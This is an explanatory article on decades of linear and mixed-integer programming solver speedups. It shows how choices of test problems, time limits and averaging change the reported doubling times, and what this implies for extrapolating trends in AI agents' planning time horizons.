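# What decades of optimization solver speedups say about extrapolating AI planning trends

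## Solvers, planning and exponential trends

Linear programming is a mathematical method for dividing limited resources among competing uses. A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear constraints, where "linear" means that each unknown quantity is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added. The quantities may be fractions. In a mixed-integer program (MIP), some of them must be whole numbers, such as the number of crews an airline sends to Chicago. Airlines, oil companies, railways and power utilities use these programs to plan production, routes and timetables. The software they rely on, called a solver, finds a best solution to any problem of a given class and proves that none is better.

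Optimization solvers grew out of military planning. The US Air Force asked the mathematician George Dantzig for ways to allocate resources in problems with hundreds or thousands of variables (*Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize*, Quanta Magazine, 2025), and in 1947 he developed the simplex method. Its first serious test, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days of calculation, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). Robert Bixby co-founded the company that released the commercial solver CPLEX in 1988 and later co-founded its rival, Gurobi. Much of the record on solver speed therefore comes from someone who had a commercial interest in solvers and access to their old versions.

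Those old versions make the record unusual, because anyone who has kept a solver from 1988 can run it and its successors on the same problem, on a newer machine, and compare the times. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to work on a task over many steps without a person directing each one, have a much shorter record, and forecasters extrapolate from it in much the same way. The main difference is that solver developers measure machine time on fixed problems, while evaluators of AI agents measure the length of task that an agent can complete.

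### A production plan with two products

Suppose a workshop makes two products. A unit of the first earns 5 and takes one hour of labour and 5 kilograms of material. A unit of the second earns 8 and takes one hour and 9 kilograms. The workshop has 6 hours and 45 kilograms. If it makes x units of the first and y of the second, its problem is:

maximize 5x + 8y
subject to x + y ≤ 6, 5x + 9y ≤ 45, and x, y ≥ 0.

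This is an LP because maximizing a profit is the same as minimizing its negative. The numbers come from *Integer Programming*, a textbook chapter by Bradley, Hax and Magnanti (1977). The best plan is x = 2.25 and y = 3.75, which earns 41.25 and uses up all the labour and material.

If the products are paints, the workshop can carry out that plan. If they are tables, it needs whole numbers. Rounding to 2 and 4 fails because it would take 46 kilograms, more than the workshop has. The nearest plan that the workshop can carry out, 2 and 3, earns only 34. The best whole-number plan is to make none of the first product and 5 of the second, which earns 40 and is very different from the fractional plan. Bradley, Hax and Magnanti note that rescaling the numbers can move the two plans arbitrarily far apart.

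Requiring whole numbers makes the best plan harder to find. The plans that satisfy an LP's constraints fill a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and if a best plan exists, one lies at a corner. A corner with no better neighbour is the best overall, so a search can move from corner to corner and stop when no neighbour is better. Whole-number plans are separate points, and one that is better than all those around it may still be worse than one far away. With two products, a person can list every point. With 50 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 10^15 combinations, and each further decision doubles the count.

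In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that LPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. MIP in general, however, is NP-hard, as the survey *Operational Research* (2023) notes. No known method is guaranteed to solve every MIP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a class. It doesn't limit how much faster solvers can become on the instances that companies bring to them, which are the ones developers have used to measure progress.

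### The methods inside a solver

**The simplex method** moves along the edges of the polygon. In the workshop example, it starts at (0, 0), where the workshop makes nothing, then moves to (0, 5), worth 40, and then to (2.25, 3.75), worth 41.25. It stops there because the next corner, (6, 0), is worth only 30. A variant, the dual simplex method, is good at repairing an old answer after someone adds a constraint, so it suits a solver that must work through thousands of nearly identical LPs.

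**Barrier methods**, also called interior-point methods, move through the inside of the polygon. They descend from a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. The solver adds to the cost a logarithmic penalty that rises without limit as a plan approaches any constraint. It then weakens the penalty step by step, so that the best point moves towards the optimum. A final stage, called crossover, moves from there to an exact corner. Barrier methods run well across many processor cores and simplex methods hardly do, which is why, as Bixby reports, barrier methods are increasingly often faster on large LPs solved from scratch.

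**Branch-and-bound** solves one MIP by solving many LPs. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which gives 41.25 for the workshop. Every whole-number plan earns a whole number, so none can earn more than 41. The solver then splits the problem on a fractional variable, requiring y to be at most 3 in one branch and at least 4 in the other. The first branch gives (3, 3), a whole-number plan worth 39. The second gives (1.8, 4), worth 41, so the solver splits again, on x. Requiring x to be at least 2 leaves no possible plan, and requiring it to be at most 1 gives (1, 4.44), worth about 40.56. One more split on y produces (1, 4), worth 37, and (0, 5), worth 40. No branch remains open, which proves that 40 is the optimum. The search took seven LPs. SMU's handout *Branch-and-Bound Example 2* works through the same problem but splits on x first and needs nine, and the order of splitting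 matters far more on large problems.

**Cutting planes** are extra constraints that remove fractional plans without removing any whole-number plan. Adding three quarters of the labour constraint to one quarter of the material constraint gives 2x + 3y ≤ 15.75. For whole x and y the left side is a whole number, so it cannot exceed 15. The tighter constraint 2x + 3y ≤ 15 cuts off the point (2.25, 3.75), and the LP's new best corner is (0, 5), so no branching is needed. Cuts seldom eliminate branching on real problems, though they sometimes come close. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) shows a supply-chain scheduling model on which the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 branches, while the 2007 version applied 215 cuts and needed 12 branches.

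**Presolve** simplifies a problem before the main search starts. Bixby's example is to maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers, positive or negative, of any size. Branch-and-bound never finishes, because each time it restricts one variable, the other can change to compensate. Dividing the constraint by two and rounding down gives x + y ≤ 0, which removes the difficulty. Bixby found this pattern in a customer's model with only 51 variables, where a solver had searched 32 million branches over 1.4 days without improving its best plan or its bound.

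Modern solvers use all of these together, and no single one accounts for the gains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes this point when it describes the progress as cumulative.

### Speedups and doubling times

An algorithmic speedup is how many times faster newer software runs than older software on the same machine. A hardware speedup is how many times faster the same software runs on a newer machine. The two multiply, so a 20-fold algorithmic speedup and a 50-fold hardware speedup together make the computation 1,000 times faster.

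Hardware and algorithmic speedups are different kinds of number, however. A faster processor helps nearly every program by a similar factor, whereas the gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, as Cook (2012) points out in *Moore's law squared*. If a method whose running time grows with the square of the problem size N replaces one whose time grows with the cube, the speedup is proportional to N, so it is 100 times larger for a problem 100 times larger. Any quoted algorithmic speedup is therefore based on a choice of problem size, even if that size isn't stated.

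To compare gains over different periods, analysts convert them to a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity becomes twice as large. A gain of factor S contains log2(S) doublings. If it took T months, then

doubling time = T / log2(S).

An eightfold gain in 36 months is three doublings, one every 12 months. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The formula uses only the two end points, so it gives the same doubling time for steady growth as for a single jump followed by years without improvement.

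OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made an early comparison between the efficiency gains of neural networks and those of MIP solvers. Solver speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a trend the paper called "surprisingly consistent".

### The production-planning model in the PCAST report

The best-known figure in this field comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 review of federal computing research by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). A one-page box titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law" included an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years.) A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming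 algorithms of 1988 took about one minute in 2003. PCAST put the speedup at a factor of roughly 43 million, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

The arithmetic is correct, since 82 years is about 43 million minutes. Over 180 months, the hardware factor corresponds to a doubling in speed every 18 months and the algorithmic factor to a doubling every 11.7 months. Combined, they double speed every 7.1 months.

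PCAST's figure of 82 years, though, appears to have been calculated rather than timed. Bixby describes what looks like the experiment behind it, which used a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he ran the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, an algorithmic speedup of about 43,500 times since 1988. Multiplying 29.8 days by a hardware factor of 1,000 gives 81.6 years. PCAST's figure thus combines a directly measured algorithmic speedup with a round estimate of the hardware speedup. Bixby gives the algorithm as Dantzig's primal simplex, so the "algorithmic" speedup here came from 15 years of better engineering around a method from 1947.

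All of these figures describe one model. Bixby's average over a collection of LPs, for almost the same years, was 3,300, about a thirteenth as large. PCAST nevertheless introduced the example by claiming that algorithms had outpaced processors "in many areas", and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, objected that the supporting data came from linear solvers. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in a research brief also titled *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, drew on 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. They found that roughly half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change how and where people could use them. LP is one of the successes, which is partly why people remember it.

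### From solvers to AI agents

This section uses "AI planning" in two senses. In formal planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their effects, and must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In the looser sense, planning is an AI agent's ability to complete a long task with many steps. This ability is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The research organization METR introduced this measure in 2025 and publishes its current estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

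A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

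Solver speed cannot be converted into this measure at a fixed rate. If a crude solver that tries every combination of yes-or-no decisions becomes 1,000 times faster, it can handle ten more decisions in the same time. If it becomes 43,000 times faster, it can handle about fifteen more. Even if its speed doubled every year for decades, the largest problem it could solve in that time would grow by only one decision a year. Real solvers do far better because they use bounds, cuts and presolve, but how much better varies from one problem to the next. The doubling time for solvers therefore cannot be used to estimate the doubling time for agents. The solver record is useful instead as a long case history of how exponential trends in problem-solving software behave.

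Forecasters most need such a history to give them some idea of when exponential growth continues. The trend line itself gives little warning of a slowdown. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because it has seen no evidence of the growth slowing. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because the early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. That is a sound reason not to forecast a ceiling from the data, but it does not show that the ceiling is far off.

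LP solvers have improved both more and less than people expected. In the mid-1980s, people generally felt that LP software was fully mature, but the gains on the production-planning model came after that. Extending the model's 1988–2003 trend from 2004 to 2015 would have predicted a further algorithmic speedup by a factor of about 2,500. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, reported no significant algorithmic improvement in LP over those years. MIP solvers, which run LP solvers inside them, kept getting faster throughout that period.

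## Re-running old solvers on the same machine

Researchers found that LP solvers stalled while MIP solvers kept getting faster by timing old and new releases on the same machine. Interpreting such a test requires knowing which releases were tested, on which instances (specific problems with their numbers filled in), the time limit for each run, and how the researcher combined the speedup ratios into one number.

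Nearly all of these experiments use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. If three instances become 1, 10 and 100 times faster, the geometric mean speedup is 10. The ordinary average would be 37, mostly because of the third instance.

### Linear programs from 1988 to 2004

Bixby timed the LP code of successive CPLEX releases from 1988 to 2002 and updated the comparison in 2004. Over those sixteen years he found an average algorithmic speedup of about 3,300 and a hardware speedup of about 1,600. Software speed therefore doubled every 16 months and machine speed every 18. Together they made LP solving about 5.3 million times faster. (Bixby's table gives the machine factor as 2,000 in the final multiplication, but the total is right only for 1,600.)

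For each model, Bixby ran the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods and counted only the fastest, a choice he concedes is disputable. This usefully measures how long someone with all three methods must wait, but it combines improvements within each method with changes in which method is fastest. By 2012 primal simplex was rarely the fastest. Bixby solved the production-planning model behind the PCAST example with primal simplex throughout, so that example isolates improvement within a single method.

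*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two earlier studies by Bixby and his co-workers, which covered LP from 1987 to 2001. The later study attributed a speedup of about 1,000 times each to machines and algorithms, together enough to cut a year of computing to under 30 seconds. From 1997 to 2001, however, the geometric mean speedup over 677 instances was only 2.3, although it exceeded 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints. A speedup of 2.3 in four years is a doubling every 3.3 years, so the 16-month doubling time for the whole period probably overstates how fast LP software was improving on typical models by the end of it.

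### Twelve CPLEX releases on one set of MIPs

In late 2007 Bixby ran a much larger test on MIPs. He started from a library of 2,791 models he had gathered from universities and companies over almost twenty years. According to his 2015 slides, he removed 559 easy models, 348 duplicates and 22 whose LPs were too hard. He gives the size of the remaining set as 1,892 models in his 2012 article and 1,852 in the slides. The figure in the slides is more likely to be right, because it also appears in two other accounts of CPLEX tests.

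He recompiled twelve releases, from version 1.2 (1991), the first that could handle MIPs, to version 11 (2007), for a bank of identical machines. He ran each release at its default settings on every model, with a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

Bixby then compared each release only with the one before it. For each pair, he took the models that at least one of the two releases had solved and divided the older release's time by the newer one's, counting a failed run as 30,000 seconds. He then took the geometric mean of each pair's ratios and multiplied the eleven means together, which gave a product of more than 29,000.

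This kind of long-run figure is a chained speedup. If version 2 is three times as fast as version 1, and version 3 is twice as fast as version 2, the chained speedup is six, even if nobody has compared versions 1 and 3 directly. Bixby calls the 29,000 a "projected" improvement. The models change from one pair of versions to the next, so the product isn't the average of any single set of runs. With a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a single model could show a 29,000-fold speedup only if version 11 solved it in about one second or less.

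Bixby extended the series past CPLEX 11 with a different product, Gurobi. Public benchmarks in 2009 indicated that Gurobi's first release was about as fast as CPLEX 11, so he treated the two as equal and measured later Gurobi releases against the first. He found a further speedup of 16.2 times by version 5.0, in 2012. Multiplied by the earlier factor of 29,000, this gives about 470,000 since 1991, or a doubling every 13 months. His 2015 slides give only 12.8 for the same Gurobi releases, but extend the series to version 6.5, for a total of over 1.1 million since 1991. That is a speedup of 1.8 times a year, or a doubling every 14 months.

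The discrepancy between 16.2 and 12.8 hardly affects the doubling time. A speedup of 470,000 is about 19 doublings, so a twofold error in the total would add or remove only one. Doubling times are therefore more stable than the speedups they are calculated from, but they also make large discrepancies between speedups look small.

A third figure comes from the team that compiled MIPLIB, a standard public collection of MIPs. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) reports an algorithmic speedup of 55,000 between CPLEX 1.2 and 12.2 on an internal set of 1,852 instances. With faster machines, the total was roughly 100 million in 20 years. The 55,000 is close enough to Bixby's 29,000, on a test set of the same size, to suggest that it is also a chained figure.

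### The first release against the last

Andrea Lodi, an optimization researcher then at the University of Bologna, compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0. Koch and colleagues report his result as a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 MIPs. Bixby multiplied the speedups between successive releases over the same range and got a figure more than 400 times as large. Since the software was the same and the test sets were similar, most of the difference presumably comes from how they selected and averaged the ratios.

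Lodi also counted how many models each release could solve within 30,000 seconds on the same hardware. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of 1,852 MIPs (about 280), and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1% (about 1,240). This count doesn't require averaging speedup ratios, and it may be more useful to a company with one particular model because it estimates the chance of getting a proven answer overnight.

The disagreement is smaller for the later part of the period. Hvattum, Løkketangen and Glover cite Lodi for a speedup of 7.47 times from CPLEX 6.5, which Bixby dates to 1998, to CPLEX 11, and another source for a speedup of about 30 times between the same versions.

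Koch and colleagues also summarize two more direct comparisons over shorter periods. In one, Bixby and four co-authors compared CPLEX 5.0 (1997) with CPLEX 8.0 (2002) on 758 MIPs and found a geometric mean speedup of about 12. On the models that took the older version more than 27 hours, the average speedup was 528.

Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling, who both worked on CPLEX, extended that study to version 12.5 (2012) and found an overall speedup of 4.71 on 2,928 models. The starting point appears to be version 8.0, because the summary describes the hard models as those that were challenging for that version. On these hard models, the average speedup was 78.6. The old version reached the 10,000-second time limit on 732 models (25%), and the new one on 87 (3%). Koch and colleagues consider 4.71 an underestimate because, for hundreds of models, the old version's recorded time is only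 the point at which the run stopped.

### The best solvers of 2001 against the best of 2020

All of these studies followed CPLEX or its successor in the chain, and most of the people who ran them had worked on the software. Koch and colleagues instead compared the best solvers from around 2001 with those from 2020, whichever company had produced them. Two of the four authors still had ties to solver software. Timo Berthold works for FICO, which sells the solver Xpress, and Thorsten Koch has spent decades at the Zuse Institute Berlin, where the rival solver SCIP originated.

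The comparison uses virtual best solvers, imagined solvers that always pick the fastest available program for each instance. The old one combined CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2. The new one combined CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0, Xpress 8.11 and, for LPs only, MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4.

They compared groups of solvers because following a single product would have mixed the field's progress with changes specific to that product. When they tested the three main commercial MIP solvers for MIPLIB 2010, the averages were nearly equal, but on individual instances the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. For each benchmark instance, at least one of the three solved it within an hour, but years passed before any single solver could do this for all of them. The drawback of using groups is that nobody can trace a gain to a particular change in a particular program. The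 new group also has more solvers than the old one, which by itself makes its best time a little better.

To isolate the effect of hardware, Koch and colleagues needed a program that had not changed. One of the two they found was the barrier method of CPLEX 7, which they ran on 33 LPs on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the 3.6 GHz Intel i7 from their main study. The i7 was 21 times faster on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47.

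The second test used 16 network-flow problems, in which goods must move through a network at the lowest cost. CPLEX has a special simplex code for these problems. The researchers inferred that this code had not changed in twenty years, because versions 7.0 and 12.10 took the same number of steps on every instance. According to the slides by Koch, Berthold and colleagues that share the paper's title, version 7.0's average time fell from 1,146 seconds on the Pentium to 55.6 on the i7, a factor of 20.6. Version 12.10 took 55.8 seconds on the i7, so two decades of improvements in compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) had made almost no difference to this code's speed.

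When other work occupied the rest of the i7's cores, however, the same problems took 121 seconds, and the hardware speedup fell to 9.5. The factor of 20 that Koch and colleagues adopted therefore applies to a program running alone on the machine.

For the main comparison, which measured the software speedup, Koch and colleagues ran both ensembles on the i7. The test set contained 60 LPs and 339 MIPs, with the MIPs taken from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. They left out MIPs that the new ensemble could not solve in six hours, and instances too quick to time properly. They calculated speedups only where both ensembles finished within 24 hours, which left 56 LPs and 105 MIPs.

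On those instances, the new ensemble was about nine times faster for LP and about 50 times faster for MIP. Both numbers are shifted geometric means, with one second added to every run time so that tiny differences between very short runs don't distort the result. Multiplying them by the hardware factor gives total speedups of about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MIP.

Speedups varied widely between individual MIPs. In a sample comparing the old ensemble on the Pentium with the new one on the i7, they ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold, including the gain from hardware. The instance with the largest speedup went from 28,354 branches and 32 hours to one branch and under three seconds. Another instance, which ran 57 times faster, still needed 192,719 branches, down from 467,454.

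The old ensemble could not solve 149 of the study's 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances within a day, even on the modern machine. (Koch and colleagues also give this number as 156, but their figure of 62% matches 149.) The new ensemble solved all 149 in a geometric mean time of 104 seconds, and 123 of them in under ten minutes. Dividing one day by 104 seconds would give a speedup of 830, but Koch and colleagues decline to report that as a finding because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. They instead report the speedup of 50 alongside the number of newly solvable instances, which seems the most honest way to present such data.

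Koch and colleagues' factor of nine for LP appears to conflict with Bixby's statement that LP algorithms have barely improved since 2004. Part of the gain may date from before 2004. Koch and colleagues also note that a given method in a given solver often did not get faster, even though the best available choice did. Barrier methods also became able to use several cores. The new programs could use eight threads (streams of instructions that run at the same time), while the old ones, except for some barrier codes, used only one. Part of what the study counts as algorithmic speedup in both LP and MIP therefore comes from software using hardware that did not exist in 2001.

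### The doubling times side by side

The table converts each result into a doubling time. For the 2001 to 2020 comparison, it assumes a 20-year interval, as Koch and colleagues do.

| Comparison | Period | Instances and method | Algorithmic speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, Bixby | 1988–2004 | best of three methods for each model | 3,300 | 16 months |
| LP, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 56; virtual best solvers | 9 | 6.3 years |
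| MIP, Bixby, CPLEX | 1991–2007 | 1,892 (or 1,852); chained | 29,000 | 13 months |
| MIP, Bixby, CPLEX then Gurobi | 1991–2012 | as above, with Gurobi's own tests | 470,000 | 13 months |
| MIP, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues | 1991–2010 | 1,852; apparently chained | 55,000 | 14 months |
| MIP, Lodi | 1991–2007 | 1,734; first release against last | 67.9 | 32 months |
| MIP, Bixby and co-authors | 1997–2002 | 758; direct | 12 | 17 months |
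| MIP, Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002–2012 | 2,928; direct | 4.71 | 4.5 years |
| MIP, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 105; virtual best solvers | 50 | 3.5 years |

All nine rows show software getting faster on fixed hardware, but at different rates, even for similar years. A doubling time of 13 months, continued for 20 years, would produce a speedup of about 360,000, whereas Koch and colleagues measured 50 on the MIPs that both ensembles could solve. The two periods overlap by more than a decade and the two methods treat unsolved instances differently, so this gap isn't evidence that the trend broke. But a forecaster looking for a single solver trend in this literature could choose a doubling time from about one year to more than six.

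Hardware progress also slowed between the two LP studies. Bixby's factor of 1,600 in 16 years is a doubling every 18 months, while the later study's factor of 20 in 20 years is a doubling every 4.6 years. The later figure leaves out additional cores, which account for much of the more recent progress in chips.

### How the 13-month figure reached AI forecasting

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, brought the fastest of these trends into the study of AI progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they built on Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress and replotted Bixby's results by release date instead of version number, which gave their doubling time of 13 months over 21 years. For comparison, they estimated that Moore's law had yielded a gain of about 1,500 times over the same period.

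Hernandez and Brown's own measurement of AI progress covered a much shorter period than the solver record. They found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. They turned to solvers for the long history that AI lacked, and suggested that optimization problems which attract heavy investment might follow something like an algorithmic Moore's law. They argued that long-term exponential progress in AI efficiency would be more plausible if their seven-year trend extended an older one of the same kind.

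They acknowledged several weaknesses, including Bixby's commercial interest and the effect of the time limit. MIP also showed more algorithmic progress in those years than any related field they knew of, so it is a poor guide to typical progress. Grace had likewise advised readers to treat her estimates as optimistic, partly because people notice problems where progress is fast.

Two errors in their account matter more for anyone who relies on the figure. They describe the measure as the total time spent searching for optimal solutions to all the problems in the benchmark, but Bixby describes multiplying together geometric means of the ratios between successive releases. These measures can give very different results. By Lodi's counts, CPLEX 11.0 failed on 32.9% of the 1,852 models, and each failure adds 30,000 seconds to the total. CPLEX 1.2 could have used at most 30,000 seconds on each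 model, so total search time on that set can have fallen by a factor of at most 1/0.329, or about three, which is far below 29,000.

Koch, Achterberg and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2010. They plotted the geometric mean speedup for CPLEX next to the fall in total solution time for Xpress, and warned readers not to compare the two directly.

The second error is in the labelling. Hernandez and Brown present the result under a heading about linear programming and call MIPs a subset of it, but an LP is the special case of a MIP with no whole-number variables. A reader could easily conclude that LP solvers had improved steadily for 21 years. Yet in the article that supplied the data, Bixby warned that stalled LP algorithms might become a bottleneck again.

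### What a fixed machine isolates

These experiments can identify the cause of a speedup, because when two releases solve the same instance on the same machine, a large difference in time must come from the software. But they are hard to set up. Koch and colleagues had to obtain old versions from IBM, FICO and MOSEK and borrow a working Pentium III, and the old programs would not run on one of their newer systems. They regard twenty years as about the limit for such a comparison.

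Measurement noise could obscure a 20% gain between neighbouring releases, but it could not produce a 50-fold speedup averaged over 105 instances. The i7 changes its clock speed with its load, so timings often vary by 25% or more. MIP solvers are also sensitive to the order of a problem's constraints, which has no mathematical significance. To measure this, Koch and colleagues shuffled each instance ten times and scored how much the number of branches varied. The average score was 0.14 for the old ensemble and 0.07 for the new one on a single thread.

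Re-running old solvers on the same machine cannot show which idea in the software produced the gain. Vendors don't disclose everything they add, and the additions interact. For example, one presolve step may remove variables and so allow another step to remove more. If a developer switches one feature off, others often make up part of the loss, so the features' separate contributions do not add up to the total gain.

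Hardware and software also don't separate as cleanly as multiplying their speedups implies. In 2015, Bixby asked his audience to choose between the latest software on a 1991 machine and 1991 software on the latest machine. He said the first would be about 400 times faster. Dividing his algorithmic speedup of 1.1 million by a hardware speedup of about 2,800 gives that figure. Testing it would be very hard, because Koch and colleagues found no current solver that would run even on the 32-bit computers of 2001. Newer methods often need memory and processors that older machines lacked.

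Better algorithms can reduce the benefit of new hardware. Most new MIP methods are designed to reduce the number of branches, and the new ensemble solved 25 of the 339 MIPs without any branching, while the old one solved two that way. New hardware mainly offers more cores, which help most when there are many branches to explore at once.

A speedup ratio also requires two solve times, so it can't measure the change when a problem first becomes solvable. In 2008 researchers published an LP with about 29 million variables that no solver could handle. The following year CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and a later machine with 88 cores and modern software needed 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues count a speedup of 200 over ten years, but remark that progress in the first year was infinite. In their experience, MIPs follow this pattern even more strongly. An algorithmic advance first makes the instance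 solvable. Better software and hardware then both reduce the solve time until the instance is easy, and after that most of the speedup comes from hardware.

The speedup of 50 therefore covers only MIPs that the old software could already solve, usually without much trouble. Just 14 instances took the old ensemble between two and 24 hours. People also tend to build models that current solvers can handle, and Koch, Achterberg and colleagues caution that developers then tune their solvers to models they already know to be solvable.

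## How the choice of problems, time limit and average changes the result

Bixby and Lodi both measured how much faster CPLEX became at solving MIPs between versions 1.2 and 11, using similar test sets. Bixby found a 29,000-fold speedup, and Lodi found a 68-fold speedup. Most of the gap comes from how they treated MIPs that a version could not solve within the time limit. A test set of two MIPs is enough to reproduce the gap.

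### Chained and direct comparisons

Take three versions of a solver, A, B and C, and a limit of 1,000 seconds for each run:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Instance 2 | unsolved | unsolved | 1 second |

Bixby compared two releases only on models that at least one of them had solved, so the comparison of A with B uses only instance 1, and the speedup is 10. The comparison of B with C uses both instances. Instance 1 again runs 10 times faster, and instance 2 goes from the full 1,000 seconds to 1 second, a ratio of 1,000. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, so the chained speedup from A to C is 10 × 100 = 1,000.

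A direct comparison of A with C gives ratios of 100 and 1,000, whose geometric mean is about 316.

The whole difference comes from leaving instance 2 out of the step from A to B. If the analyst kept it in and recorded 1,000 seconds for both versions, its ratio would be 1, the mean for that step would fall from 10 to 3.16, and the chained speedup would be 3.16 × 100 = 316, the same as the direct figure. Chained and direct speedups can differ only if the set of instances changes from link to link, because on a fixed set B's times cancel when the analyst multiplies the two means.

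The choice of problems changed the result of Bixby's test a great deal because the early releases solved so few of the models. By Lodi's count, CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of them. Bixby found the next release, 2.1, to be about 3.1 times faster, but only on models that at least one of the two releases could solve. If those made up a quarter of the test set, and the rest counted as unchanged, the speedup over the whole set would be only 1.3. Bixby's overall figure multiplies the full 3.1 by the speedups of later releases on other models, so it can reach 29,000 even if no single model became 29,000 times faster to solve.

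Direct comparison has the opposite fault, because the time limit caps every ratio. Version A might have needed a year for instance 2, but the comparison counts it as 1,000 seconds. Similarly, a model that CPLEX 11 solved in 100 seconds could add a ratio of at most 300 to Lodi's average, however long CPLEX 1.2 would have needed. Models that neither release solved add a ratio of 1 and lower the average. CPLEX 11 solved only about 1,240 of the 1,852 models in the collection on which Lodi counted solved models. If the 1,734 models in his average came from that collection, both releases failed on roughly 490 of them. Leaving those out would raise his figure from 68 to about 360.

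The two figures measure different things. Bixby's chained figure multiplies together the speedups users got from each upgrade on problems that were solvable at the time. Lodi's is closer to the speedup from moving a fixed set of models from the oldest release to the newest, if every failed run is counted as taking exactly 30,000 seconds. A forecaster who extends the chained trend is implicitly assuming that new problems will keep becoming solvable and that solvers will then get faster on those too.

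### Time limits and penalties

Koch and colleagues showed how much such conventions can change a result. They calculated the speedup in several ways from a single set of runs, in which the virtual best solvers of 2001 and 2020 attempted the benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017. They varied the time limit and also applied a penalty, used by some benchmarkers, that counts an unsolved instance as taking 10 or 100 times the limit.

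| Time limit | Unsolved counts as the limit | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The software and the instances are the same in all six cells, so the figures grow from left to right only because the penalty for each failure grows. If the old solvers fail on a share f of the instances and the new ones solve every instance, a penalty ten times as large multiplies the geometric mean by 10^f. Each step in the 24-hour row is a factor of about 4.9, which corresponds to a share of 0.69. In the one-hour row it is about 6.1, or a share of 0.78, because the old solvers fail more often when they have less time. These shares are somewhat above the 62% of benchmark instances that only the new solvers could handle, perhaps because the calculation left out the easiest instances. The speedup of 8,125 therefore mostly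 reflects how often the old solvers failed and how large a penalty the analyst chose for each failure.

Koch and colleagues therefore advise against combining the 50-fold speedup, measured on instances that both old and new solvers could solve, with the count of 149 newly solvable instances.

Even measuring speedup only on instances that both programs solve favours the weaker one. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, imagine a solver that only checks whether setting every variable to zero satisfies the constraints, on problems with no objective to minimize. It would fail on nearly all of them, but no rival could be faster on the few it solved, so a comparison restricted to those could never show it to be slower.

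Counting each unsolved instance as if it had finished at the time limit also understates how much slower the weaker program is. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch illustrate this with their own software, comparing the 2012 release of SCIP with an old copy of its predecessor SIP, an academic solver from the 1990s. On the 87 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2010, SIP came out only about five times slower, but it solved no more than 16 instances, while SCIP solved 65. They consider the number of solved instances much more important than the slowdown factor, which they describe as a lower bound on something that is probably arbitrarily large.

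The measured speedup also depends on how many easy instances are left out. Researchers usually discard instances that are too quick to time, and Koch and colleagues point out that a higher threshold for "too easy" produces a higher speedup. An earlier comparison of solvers from 1996 to 2011 helps explain why. Most of the gain came from the difficult instances, while those that were already quick to solve hadn't become quicker.

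### How an instance goes from unsolvable to easy

The maintainers of MIPLIB sort its instances into three groups. An instance is "easy" if an unmodified solver can finish it within an hour on a standard desktop computer, using at most 16 threads. It is "hard" if someone has solved it, but only with a longer run, unusual hardware or a specialized method. It is "open" if nobody has reported solving it. Standard desktops improve over the years, so instances can become easy through better hardware as well as better software.

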